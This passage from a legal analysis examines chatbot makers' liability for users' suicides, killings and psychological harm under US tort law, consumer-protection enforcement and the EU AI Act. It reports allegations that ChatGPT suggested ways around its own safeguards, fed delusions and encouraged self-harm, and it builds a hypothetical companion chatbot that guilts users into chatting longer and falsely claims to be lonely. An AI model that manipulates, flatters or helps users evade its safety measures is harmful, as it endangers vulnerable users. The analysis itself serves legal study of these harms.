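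Treating a chatbot as a product avoids the problem of intent, because the jury asks whether the design was defective and whether the maker could have foreseen the danger. But courts have been reluctant to apply product law to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court in California held that the book's contents weren't a product. The court distinguished the book from navigation charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. People can use a chatbot either way, to explore an idea or to decide what to do next.

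Even if an AI system counts as a product, plaintiffs need a defect connected to the user's choice, since a knife maker isn't liable for a stabbing. A carmaker that leaves childproof locks off the rear doors can't easily blame a child for opening one, because the locks are there to prevent that. This example is probably the best model for claims about weak safeguards, and it is consistent with the *Garcia* ruling, which relied on design features. A ruling that the system isn't a product wouldn't necessarily end a case. In the Los Angeles social media litigation, the court held in 2023 that the apps were not products but let the negligence claims proceed.

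### OpenAI's answer in the Raine case

In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI attributed any harm to the teenager's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT." According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the company pointed out that its terms of use bar people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and bar everyone from using it for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also invoked Section 230, Lawler (2025) reports in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*.

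In California, misuse is a complete defense to a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it and it should count as the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI will struggle to meet that standard. It forbids conversations about suicide, so it evidently anticipated them, and its own software was flagging Adam Raine's messages for self-harm. It is also easy to foresee that teenagers will use a popular app without permission. Raine's family also alleges that ChatGPT itself suggested a pretext for getting around its safeguards. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, said that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act," according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. Tech Justice Law likewise calls the death of Joshua Enneking, 26, a foreseeable result of releasing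 an inadequately tested product.

OpenAI also relies on a clause limiting its liability, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The clause looks weak against a 16-year-old's family because minors in California can generally disaffirm their contracts, and courts there don't usually let a seller disclaim strict liability for a physical injury.

Raine's earlier illness is a better defense, but it isn't a superseding cause, because it came before the conversations. It is relevant to whether he would have died without them. OpenAI also says he was taking a medication that could make suicidal thoughts worse. How much this matters depends on when he started taking it and whether the dose changed. But the more often he told ChatGPT about his history, the harder it is for the company to argue that his death was unforeseeable.

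According to OpenAI, ChatGPT urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times. That is good evidence against the claim that the company failed to warn him, and it weakens the argument that better advice would have saved him. But the warnings don't refute the claim that ChatGPT should have stopped discussing suicide with him. Jurors would have to consider what Raine would have done if ChatGPT had stopped replying, and his reaction to messages he could scroll past is only limited evidence of that.

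### When a user harms someone else

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California state court that December (Fortune, 2025). His own estate then brought *Lyons v. OpenAI* in federal court. Its lawyers say that his mental health had been declining since 2018, with unsafe drinking and suicidal actions, and that hundreds of hours with GPT-4o confirmed his belief that his family was spying on him (Hagens Berman).

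The April 2026 ruling in *Lyons* is about which court should hear the dispute, but Judge Seeborg's reasons for letting both suits continue are relevant to causation. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he wrote that whether GPT-4o caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions and violence isn't necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide by encouraging delusions and self-harm. OpenAI may also have known about one risk but not the other.

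A court could therefore find that OpenAI should have foreseen suicides among its users but not killings by them, and reject only the mother's claim. In other respects her estate has the easier case. She hadn't agreed to any terms of use or ignored any warnings, and the special rule about suicide doesn't apply to her. Under California's standard jury instruction on superseding cause, OpenAI would have to prove, among other things, that Soelberg's attack was a highly unusual response and that the company had no reason to expect it. If a chatbot repeatedly tells a paranoid man that his mother is plotting against him, violence toward her isn't very surprising. Soelberg's estate also has to explain why it should recover money after he committed a murder.

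The claims over the Florida State University shooting are further from the suicide cases because they focus on planning. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. She argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI's motion to dismiss her suit disputes both foreseeability and any duty to warn, and no ruling on it has been publicly reported. In August 2026 a survivor filed a separate federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

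The law generally doesn't require a company to protect strangers from someone else's crime, unless it has a special relationship with one of them or helped create the danger. *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) is the best California precedent for plaintiffs who say that a company's words created the danger. A Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another motorist off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station because reckless driving was the foreseeable result of its contest. The court also rejected the station's First Amendment defense. Florida's courts similarly look for a "foreseeable zone of risk" created by the defendant.

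*Weirum* is a weaker precedent when the user already had a plan before he consulted the chatbot. The teenagers wouldn't have been racing without the contest, but a gunman who asks a chatbot for facts might have found the same facts with a search engine and carried out the same attack. The widow's lawyers will need evidence that the chatbot's replies changed whether he attacked, or when, where or how effectively.

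A company's knowledge could matter more than the content of its replies. The makers of the games in *James* knew nothing about the boy who played them, but a chatbot company has the conversations on its servers. Families of victims of the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits alleging that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but didn't report it to the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026). If they prove this, OpenAI can't easily argue that the violence was unforeseeable. They would still have to show that OpenAI had a duty to report the account, and that the police would have prevented the attack if it had.

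### Dividing the fault

Even if a user's decision doesn't break the chain of causation, it can reduce what the company pays. Jurors assign each responsible party a percentage of the fault, and state law determines how those percentages affect damages. In California, plaintiffs can recover something even if they were mostly to blame. Since 2023, Florida has barred most plaintiffs who are more than 50 percent at fault from recovering anything. When a family sues over a death, the fault of the person who died generally counts against the family's claim.

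The table assumes damages of $5 million, of which $1 million is for economic losses such as lost income. In both cases, the jury puts 40 percent of the fault on the company and 60 percent on the user.

| | California | Florida |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A family sues over the user's suicide | $2 million | Nothing |
| A family sues over someone the user killed, and the user has no money | $2.6 million: all of the economic losses and 40 percent of the rest | $5 million if the jury may not assign fault to the killer; $2 million if it may |

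The Florida range exists because of *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), in which a man was shot in a store's parking lot. The state's Supreme Court refused to let the store reduce its liability by blaming the gunman, because the store was at fault for failing to guard against that kind of crime. It is unclear whether a court would apply this rule to a chatbot maker.

It is also uncertain whether a suicide should count as the user's fault. Courts often don't let a psychiatric hospital argue that the patient was at fault, because preventing suicide was the hospital's job. OpenAI will say it never took on such a job. If the user was a teenager, jurors would ask what a reasonably careful person of the same age would have done, which is an awkward standard to apply to someone in a suicidal crisis.

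Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people divide fault when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants completed three rounds.

1. They divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI system, the company that deployed it and the system itself.
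2. They learned that the law can't assign fault to an AI system, and divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and could change their answers while a calculator displayed the result.

In the first round, 36 percent of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. Removing the system from the list often helped the company, because in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the system (73 percent), at least some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. For example, if a juror gives the victim 10 percent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI system 15, the company's share would rise to 55 percent only if it took on all of the system's blame.

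That figure overstates the effect, because someone who fills the gap by scaling up the other three shares in proportion will add a little to each. In the example, scaling gives the victim about 12 percent, the company 47 and the user 41. When Nguyen and colleagues counted only larger shifts toward the victim or user, the figure fell to 26 of 95 answers, or 27 percent.

The weight-loss case is the closest to OpenAI's argument about ignored warnings. In this scenario, a man with a kidney condition followed a diet from an AI system without first consulting a doctor, as the system had advised him to do. He also fasted on a friend's suggestion, and the fasting damaged his kidneys. In the second round, participants assigned him 64 percent of the fault on average, although Nguyen and colleagues had written the case to suggest about 50 percent. With that share, he could recover no damages in Florida.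 But the diet in the scenario was harmless, and no plaintiff would concede that a chatbot's replies were harmless.

Knowing the financial consequences made little difference to how participants divided fault. Among those who learned of a rule under which a small change in fault would greatly change the payment, 10 of 258 answers (3.9 percent) crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3 percent) among those who hadn't heard of such a rule. One person lowered the victim's share of fault from 50 percent to 49, just enough to preserve his compensation, and gave essentially the same explanation as before.

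These results are only a rough guide to a chatbot trial. The participants read a paragraph instead of hearing weeks of evidence, and didn't deliberate together. None of the cases involved suicide or psychological harm, and the victim and the user were always different people. In a suit like the Raines', the user is also the victim, so blame shifted from the AI system to that person in either role would reduce the family's award. Jurors' sympathy for a dead teenager might offset this.

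Nguyen and colleagues propose making careless AI companies and users jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the full award from whichever has the money. This would help the estate of a victim who was not the user, such as Suzanne Adams. It would not help most families suing over a user's suicide, because there is no separate user to be jointly liable with the company.

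## Can a regulator win without proving that anyone was injured?

A government that accuses a chatbot company of deceiving the public doesn't have to identify anyone the chatbot harmed, so it can avoid arguments over superseding causes and shared fault. Proving unfairness requires more evidence of harm, and causation matters again if the government seeks money to compensate people or repair the damage.

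### Deception and unfairness

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces a federal ban on deceptive and unfair business practices. Its 1983 policy statement sets out a three-part test for deception.

1. The company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers.
2. Consumers acting reasonably would have taken it that way. If the company was addressing a particular group, such as teenagers, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
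3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers chose or did.

To prove deception, the FTC doesn't have to show that the claim fooled anyone or that the company meant it to. The test for unfairness, which Congress defined in 1994, also has three parts.

1. The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
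3. Benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh it.

The word "likely" lets the FTC act before anyone is hurt, but the agency still needs evidence of danger. In 2017 a federal judge in California dismissed an unfairness claim against D-Link, which makes home routers and cameras, because the FTC hadn't identified anyone whose data had been stolen through the alleged security flaws. Several of the FTC's deception claims about D-Link's security promises survived.

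Under a 1980 FTC policy statement, an injury can be substantial if it does a small harm to many people or creates a significant risk of serious harm to a few. Emotional distress ordinarily isn't enough, but risks to health are. If a chatbot makes some users suicidal, that injury would therefore qualify, while leaving people slightly lonelier might not.

In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC held that a company's failure to warn farmers properly about its gasoline tractors was unfair but not deceptive. The tractors could spray hot fuel at a farmer who opened the fuel cap, and had burned about a dozen people, one of them fatally. The FTC found no deception because accidents were so rare among more than a million tractors that the company's silence hadn't given buyers a false impression. Psychosis after chatbot use may be similarly rare. If a company has said nothing about the risk, a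 government may do better to allege unfairness, but deception will usually be easier to prove if the company has promised that its chatbot is safe.

### How governments prove that a claim is misleading

The main evidence is usually the company's own words. When a claim is explicit or its implication is obvious, the FTC can decide what it means without asking consumers. A federal appeals court accepted this in *Kraft v. FTC* (1992), a dispute over what Kraft's advertisements implied about the amount of calcium in its cheese slices.

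If an advertisement's meaning is less clear, lawyers can use a copy test, in which researchers show people the advertisement and ask what they think it means. The advertisement doesn't have to mislead a majority of buyers. Firestone once advertised "The Safe Tire," and about 15 percent of the tire buyers surveyed thought this meant every tire was free of defects. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding of deception, saying it would be hard to overturn such a finding if an advertisement misled even 10 percent of buyers.

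The FTC presumes that explicit claims and claims about health or safety are material. A company can try to rebut this presumption with evidence that consumers didn't care about the claim.

Companies must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, and for health and safety claims this usually means scientific evidence. A company that calls an untested chatbot safe has broken this rule even if the chatbot later turns out to be harmless. Scientific uncertainty usually helps the defendant in an injury suit, but under this rule it weakens the company's defense. If nobody knows whether long conversations can worsen delusions, a company has no basis for promising that they don't. In California, public prosecutors can demand a company's supporting evidence, but private plaintiffs have to prove that the claim was false.

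### An example: "safe for teenagers"

Suppose a company advertises its chatbot to parents as "safe for teenagers," and a state sues for deception. The state's expert shows the advertisement to 300 parents and shows another 300 the same advertisement without those words. In the first group, 42 percent say it means that the company has tested how the chatbot responds to teenagers in a crisis. In the second group, 12 percent say so, perhaps because they assume every company does such tests. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves 30 percent, the share of parents who got that message from the claim.

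The state then obtains the company's records, which might show that the company never ran such tests, or that it did and the chatbot discouraged simulated teenagers from talking to their parents in 70 of 1,000 conversations. Either would probably be enough. The court would probably presume that the claim was material because it is explicit and concerns safety. The company could answer with its own survey showing that parents took "safe" to mean only that the chatbot blocks sexual content, which it does reliably. But it couldn't win by pointing out that no teenager had been hurt.

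An unfairness claim against the same company needs different evidence. Suppose 2 million teenagers use the chatbot, 1 percent of them would need hospital treatment for self-harm each year without it, and using it raises that risk by a tenth. Annual cases then rise from 20,000 to 22,000. Those 2,000 extra cases are a substantial injury, even though the attributable fraction is only 9 percent and no single teenager could meet the doubling rule.

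The state still has to show that the effect is real. The E-value for a relative risk of 1.1 is about 1.4, so a fairly weak unmeasured difference between users and non-users could explain the result. The state would have a stronger case with an experiment, or with evidence that the chatbot gives dangerous replies that the company could easily have prevented. It would also have to address whether parents could have avoided the risk, and whether the chatbot's benefits to other teenagers outweigh that risk.

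### Meta's denials of addiction

In a case that tested these rules on a psychological harm, twenty-nine states alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to teenagers while telling the public otherwise. Meta asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial if the evidence leaves no real dispute. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused on June 29 in the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

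Meta's head of safety, Antigone Davis, told Congress in 2021, "I disagree with calling our products addictive." Meta argued that such a statement couldn't be false, because neither of the main manuals of mental disorders lists social media addiction. Gonzalez Rogers thought the omission wasn't decisive, partly because the American manual dates from 2013 and its publisher has since defined the term. She also noted that Meta had denied addictiveness in general terms, without mentioning a diagnosis. People could reasonably understand Meta's statements to mean that the apps weren't designed to make teenagers use them compulsively, to their own detriment, and a jury could find that claim false even if the manuals don't list the disorder.

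The same reasoning would apply to a company that said its chatbot doesn't make people delusional. The company couldn't defend that statement by pointing out that "AI psychosis" isn't a diagnosis, but a state would still need evidence of general causation, because it would have to prove that the chatbot does make some people delusional. How much causation a state must prove in a deception case depends on what the company said. For example, a state could disprove "we test our chatbot thoroughly" with the testing records alone.

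The states used Meta's internal documents to show both that its statements were false and that its executives knew it. One 2019 presentation reported that "addiction is common on IG [Instagram]," and an employee called the app a drug. A company survey of teenagers is useful evidence about their health, though a remark by an employee with no clinical training adds little. Such documents are much better evidence of what the company knew, which is an element of deception in 13 of the states, by Meta's count. Gonzalez Rogers pointed to emails about problematic use that employees had sent to Mark Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg had also agreed under oath that Meta knew such use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

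OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning could help a state prove what the company knew, but not that ChatGPT was the cause. Because OpenAI published the estimates, a state would have a hard time arguing that the company hid those particular figures.

Meta also objected that the states had no consumer survey. Gonzalez Rogers thought they didn't need one, since Meta's denials would be misleading on their face if its apps were designed to be addictive. On materiality, an expert for the states argued that people are especially likely to rely on a company's safety messages when they can't evaluate a technical product themselves. Gonzalez Rogers left the question of materiality for trial.

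Gonzalez Rogers dealt with unfairness much more briefly. Section 230 had already limited those claims to a few features: filters that alter people's appearance, tools for limiting time on the apps, and Instagram's multiple accounts. Meta argued that the states had no evidence that these features did harm. She answered that internal documents and experts had created a genuine dispute over whether Meta's design harms teenagers by causing compulsive use. She was relying on earlier rulings in the litigation, but her answer is still thin, because evidence of compulsive use doesn't show that a beauty filter injured anyone. One internal document suggested that the time-limit tools were useful as "proof points" but didn't change behavior much, which is better evidence that Meta misled parents than that the tools hurt their children.

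The judge ruled only that there was enough evidence for a trial. The states were challenging more than a hundred statements, and neither side had given the judge a final list of them.

The trial began in August and lasted about a week before Meta settled. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Meta would pay $17 billion to resolve the claims of 47 states. A later Associated Press report, *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states in trial* (Times Republican, 2026), put the total at up to $18 billion over ten years, subject to court approval. Meta also agreed to set daily time limits for children, stop sending them notifications during school hours, and limit "like" counts. The settlement left the states' allegations about addiction undecided and didn't end the suits by individuals and school districts.

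### New Mexico's verdict and what came after

New Mexico won a separate case against Meta on March 24, 2026, a day before the K.G.M. verdict in Los Angeles. A Santa Fe jury found that Meta had misled the public about the safety of its apps and ordered it to pay $375 million. The money was a civil penalty, which punishes a company rather than compensating anyone, although Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) called it damages.

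The jury arrived at that sum by finding 75,000 violations and imposing the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 who used the apps because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or who wouldn't have used them if properly informed. The state therefore had to prove an effect on teenagers' choices, but not on their health. Nobody identified the 75,000 people counted. For comparison, an average of about 180,000 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 used Instagram each month between 2018 and 2024.

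Health became central in the second phase, which Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided without a jury. The state argued that Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, and should pay to abate it. The state had to prove that Meta's apps were a cause of New Mexico's youth mental health crisis. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, analyzed a 2023 survey of students and estimated how much of the problem was due to social media.

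| Group of young people in New Mexico | Share who would not have had the problem without social media, by Ward's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Those with at least one mental health concern | 21% |
| Those with symptoms of depression | 26% |
| Those with at least one risk factor for suicide | 22% |
| Middle-school students with disordered eating | 40% |

Every figure is too low to satisfy the doubling rule, but the state, like a school district, was claiming for a whole population. Biedscheid found the estimates reasonable and held that Meta was a substantial cause of the crisis, though not the only one.

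The estimates come from a single year's survey, so reverse causation and unmeasured confounders could have inflated them. Biedscheid had other evidence on the direction of causation, including Jean Twenge's testimony about longitudinal studies and experiments. Meta's experts testified that the research doesn't definitively establish that social media causes mental illness. Biedscheid thought their approach too restrictive and noted that none of them regularly treats patients, though whether an expert treats patients has little bearing on what a survey can prove.

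On August 6 the judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment, which brought the total to $942 million. The state had proposed 15 years of funding, but he allowed five, reasoning that a longer plan would treat harms that don't yet exist. He also reduced the sum because other companies' apps had contributed to the harm. He ordered Meta to prevent its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualized conversations with New Mexicans under 18. Meta had expressed surprise that teenagers hadn't used the chatbots as instructed, but he wrote that such misuse was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected." Meta said it would appeal, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

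A second New Mexico case shows how large a penalty can be when it doesn't depend on injury. In September 2026 another jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times about privacy, hate speech and related matters on Facebook, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The jury counted 43,899,720 violations, or about 20 for every resident of the state. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the maximum penalty would have been $219 billion, but Judge Francis Mathew reduced it to $25 billion. Meta had argued that the state proved no harm and that the penalty should be between $345 million and $3.45 billion, according to Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues*.

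*Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that legal experts think Meta has a good chance of reducing the penalty on appeal. The state didn't need to prove harm to win, but harm may matter on appeal because courts reviewing a penalty often ask whether it is out of proportion to the offense.

### The states against OpenAI

In October 2026, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts under their consumer-protection laws: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had already sued the company.

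The states suing OpenAI allege that it deceived people by leading them to believe it tests ChatGPT adequately for safety while undermining safety in pursuit of profit, according to AP's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The injuries they allege are much broader, and include ChatGPT giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to kill themselves or others. Arizona says ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. In its complaint, Idaho blames OpenAI for "lost loved ones, disturbing cyberattacks, and now a plausible threat of civilizational collapse."

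The states can win on deception without proving that anyone was injured. Arizona's statute bans deceptive practices "whether or not any person has in fact been misled, deceived or damaged thereby." The state's lawyers could concentrate on comparing what OpenAI said about testing with what its records show it did. The allegations about deaths may still affect the size of a penalty, and they would matter more to any claim that ChatGPT's design is unfair.

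OpenAI says that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's figures that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. These figures are some evidence of benefit, which counts in OpenAI's favor under the unfairness test. But they provide little evidence about the few teenagers who talk to it for hours, and they don't rebut the accusation about testing.

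In August OpenAI introduced a more protective version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and the states' allegations may all concern events before then. The new version could reduce the need for a court order, but it wouldn't make earlier statements true. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections don't work as intended. No ruling in the eight suits had been reported by early December 2026.

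### Where causation comes back

How much a government or a consumer has to prove about cause and effect depends largely on the remedy.

| Remedy | Causal link usually required |
| --- | --- |
| Civil penalty | None to any injury, though the count of violations may depend on how many people the claim influenced |
| Order to stop | None for a deceptive claim; actual or likely injury for an unfair practice |
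| Disgorgement (giving up profits) | From the unlawful practice to the company's profits |
| Restitution (refunds) | From the practice to what consumers paid or lost |
| Abatement of a public nuisance | From the product to a widespread harm |
| Damages for an illness | From the wrong to this person's illness |

In the states' case against Meta, the company argued that the states' expert hadn't shown that teenagers would have used its apps less without the alleged deception. Judge Gonzalez Rogers left that dispute for trial. She also noted that Minnesota requires a causal link between the unlawful conduct and consumers' harm for restitution, but not for disgorgement.

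A government can sometimes win refunds for buyers without proving that each one believed a company's misleading claims. In *FTC v. Figgie International* (1993), a company had exaggerated how well its heat detectors would protect families from house fires. The federal appeals court in California presumed that buyers had relied on the claims, because the claims were material and the company had spread them widely. The refunds covered the price of a heat detector, not deaths or injuries in fires. A similar order against a chatbot company might return subscription fees, but people who used the free version would have no fees to recover.

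Private plaintiffs usually have to prove reliance, meaning that the deceptive claim influenced what they did. That requirement defeated *McLaughlin v. American Tobacco* (2008), one of the largest tobacco cases. Smokers of "light" cigarettes sought $800 billion under a federal racketeering law, arguing that manufacturers had fraudulently implied that lights were healthier. Judge Weinstein let them sue as a class, but the federal appeals court in New York reversed. The court reasoned that some smokers might have chosen lights for the taste, so each one's reasons needed separate proof. It also noted that the market hadn't shifted when the truth about lights became known. Two months later the Supreme Court relaxed the reliance requirement for this type of claim, but plaintiffs still had to show that the fraud had caused their loss.

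A chatbot company could make the same argument about its users. Many people started using ChatGPT because it was useful or their friends had it, and a teenager may never have read anything about its safety. Parents would be better plaintiffs if they could show that they looked for a safety claim, found one and let their child use the chatbot because of it.

California's law is more favorable to consumers. In *In re Tobacco II* (2009), the state's supreme court held that only the class representatives must prove that they relied on the deception. The deception doesn't have to be their only reason for buying, and someone exposed to a long advertising campaign needn't identify a particular advertisement. The smokers later persuaded a trial judge that the advertising for Marlboro Lights had been deceptive, but they got no money because they hadn't shown that the cigarettes were worth less than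 they had paid. An appeals court upheld that result in 2015.

The federal government's tobacco case also ended without a payment for the fraud. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that cigarette companies had spent decades fraudulently denying that smoking was addictive and deadly. But an appeals court had already ruled out making the companies give up their profits from the fraud, so she mainly ordered them to stop the deception and publish corrections.

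### What an injured user gains from a finding of deception

Suppose a state proves that a company's claim that its chatbot was "safe for teenagers" was deceptive, and the mother of a boy who died then sues the company. Courts sometimes stop a defendant from contesting an issue it lost in an earlier case. If the judge applies that rule, the company may not be able to deny that it misled parents. But the rule covers only issues that the first court actually decided, and the state never had to prove that the chatbot could make anyone suicidal. The mother would still need evidence of both general and specific causation.

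A nuisance judgment like New Mexico's is somewhat more useful to an injured person, because the judge found that the product harmed young people in general. A plaintiff could cite the same experts and documents. But Ward's estimates don't show which young people were harmed.

A safety claim may be false because the company never tested its chatbot, so proving the claim false doesn't prove that the chatbot is dangerous. A company could also warn every user that long conversations may worsen delusions and still sell a chatbot that makes some of them ill. The warning would defeat most deception claims, but a state could sue for unfairness if it had evidence of the injuries and could show that people already losing touch with reality can't reasonably be expected to heed a warning.

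## How does European law treat distorted behaviour and doubtful causation?

In the United States, governments can often win without proving an injury, but an injured user has to prove every causal link. The European Union has eased the burden of proof for both governments and injured users. Its AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems before they have hurt anyone, and its new rules on defective products will let courts presume causation in some cases where the claimant can't fully prove it. No regulator or court is publicly known to have used either law against a chatbot maker over a user's psychological injury.

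### The AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans systems that manipulate or deceive people into seriously harmful behavior. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans took effect in February 2025. Violations can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets the bans. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means.

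Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot called Wren. When users say goodnight, Wren often replies that it will be lonely without them, or hints at a secret it was about to share. These replies resulted from the company training Wren to prolong conversations; nobody wrote them. In a company experiment, 38 percent of users who got such a reply were still chatting fifteen minutes later, compared with 20 percent of those who got a plain goodnight.

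| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technique or vulnerability | Wren must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Wren must exploit a user's age, disability or specific social or economic situation |
| Material distortion of behavior | Either the objective or the effect is enough | The same |
| A decision the person would not otherwise have made | Required, and it must result from an appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision | Not mentioned |
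| Significant harm | Wren must cause it or be reasonably likely to | The same |

It probably wouldn't be enough for the company to argue that it never set out to manipulate anyone, because the European Commission thinks a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training without any human intending it. But its guidelines exempt manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the company has taken suitable precautions. A chatbot maker could use this exemption to defend sycophancy as an accident of training. The defense would be much weaker if the company had seen results like Wren's and left the replies in place.

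Lawful persuasion is also exempt, such as a chatbot openly arguing for going to bed earlier. Wren instead uses guilt to keep people talking, which benefits the company, and falsely claims to be lonely. Telling users that Wren is an AI system would reduce the deception but might not remove the pressure to stay.

The experiment is good evidence of distortion. Of the users who stayed after a plea, about 47 percent ((38 − 20) / 38) would otherwise have left. Under the doubling rule, that figure would be slightly too low to show that the plea kept any particular user online, but a regulator doesn't have to identify which users stayed because of it.

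Significant harm is much harder to show. Under the guidelines, the ban can cover a companion chatbot that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behavior. A chatbot whose humanlike design makes people use it more is lawful if it isn't reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Which category a chatbot falls into is largely a question of general causation. Wren's maker could cite the four-week British trial in which a chatbot's warmth made people sadder at parting but didn't change their emotional health. The regulator would then need evidence about people who use chatbots more heavily or are more vulnerable, or would have to argue that dependency is itself a significant harm.

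The regulator needs only a "plausible" causal link between the technique, the behavior and the harm, and the harm need not have happened yet. The guidelines exclude harm from outside events that the company couldn't reasonably foresee or control, such as depression caused by something in the user's private life. This exclusion may protect chatbot companies less than most businesses, because people tell companion chatbots about their divorces and lost jobs, and the company may have a record of these events on its servers.

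Article 5(1)(b) would be easier to use if Wren's users were children. The Commission says children form attachments to AI systems easily, and it recommends a precautionary approach when the evidence about vulnerable groups is uncertain. Adults with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder would probably qualify too, since disability includes long-term mental impairments, but someone in a first psychotic episode might not. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b) because anyone can be lonely. A case about lonely adults would therefore have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

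### The average consumer and the vulnerable one

The idea of material distortion comes from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's 2005 law against misleading and aggressive selling. Under it, a business materially distorts consumers' behavior if it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to take a "transactional decision" they wouldn't otherwise have taken. The AI Act copies most of this definition but covers decisions of any kind.

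Courts interpret "transactional decision" broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), an Italian shop advertised a discounted laptop, but a customer who went there couldn't find it. The Court of Justice held that merely entering a shop can be a transactional decision. The Commission has said that continuing to scroll through a feed can be one too, so staying in a conversation with Wren probably qualifies.

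Regulators normally judge a practice by its likely effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. They don't need a survey showing that a certain percentage of people were affected, because the test isn't statistical. In *Compass Banca* (2024), a case about an Italian lender that sold insurance alongside its loans, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions.

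A stricter test protects people who are especially vulnerable to a practice because of age, infirmity or credulity. If the company could reasonably foresee that its practice would distort the behavior only of such a group, the regulator judges the practice by its effect on the average member of that group. If the average adult ignores Wren's pleas but the average 14-year-old stays for another hour, Wren would pass the ordinary test and fail the one for teenagers.

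A likely effect is enough because the directive is meant to protect consumers' choices, and a regulator that had to wait for proof of injury would usually act too late. As with deception in US law, the authority doesn't have to show that anyone actually made a different decision. The Court of Justice has also held that a practice can be misleading even if it affects only one consumer and the company didn't mean to mislead. In that 2015 case, the cable company UPC had given a Hungarian customer the wrong end date for his contract, and he had to pay for longer than he wanted. The ruling is a useful precedent for chatbots, which give each user different replies.

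The European Commission wants regulators to read the AI Act in the same way, so that a system capable of distorting behavior can break the ban even if it hasn't been shown to do so. But the 2005 directive covers practices that distort behavior or are "likely to" do so, while in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, "reasonably likely" applies only to the harm, and the distortion must be the system's objective or its effect. A company could therefore argue that, unless it aimed to distort behavior, the regulator must prove that the system actually did. That is a reasonable reading of the wording, and the Commission itself says that the bans should be interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high. An experiment like Wren's would satisfy either interpretation.

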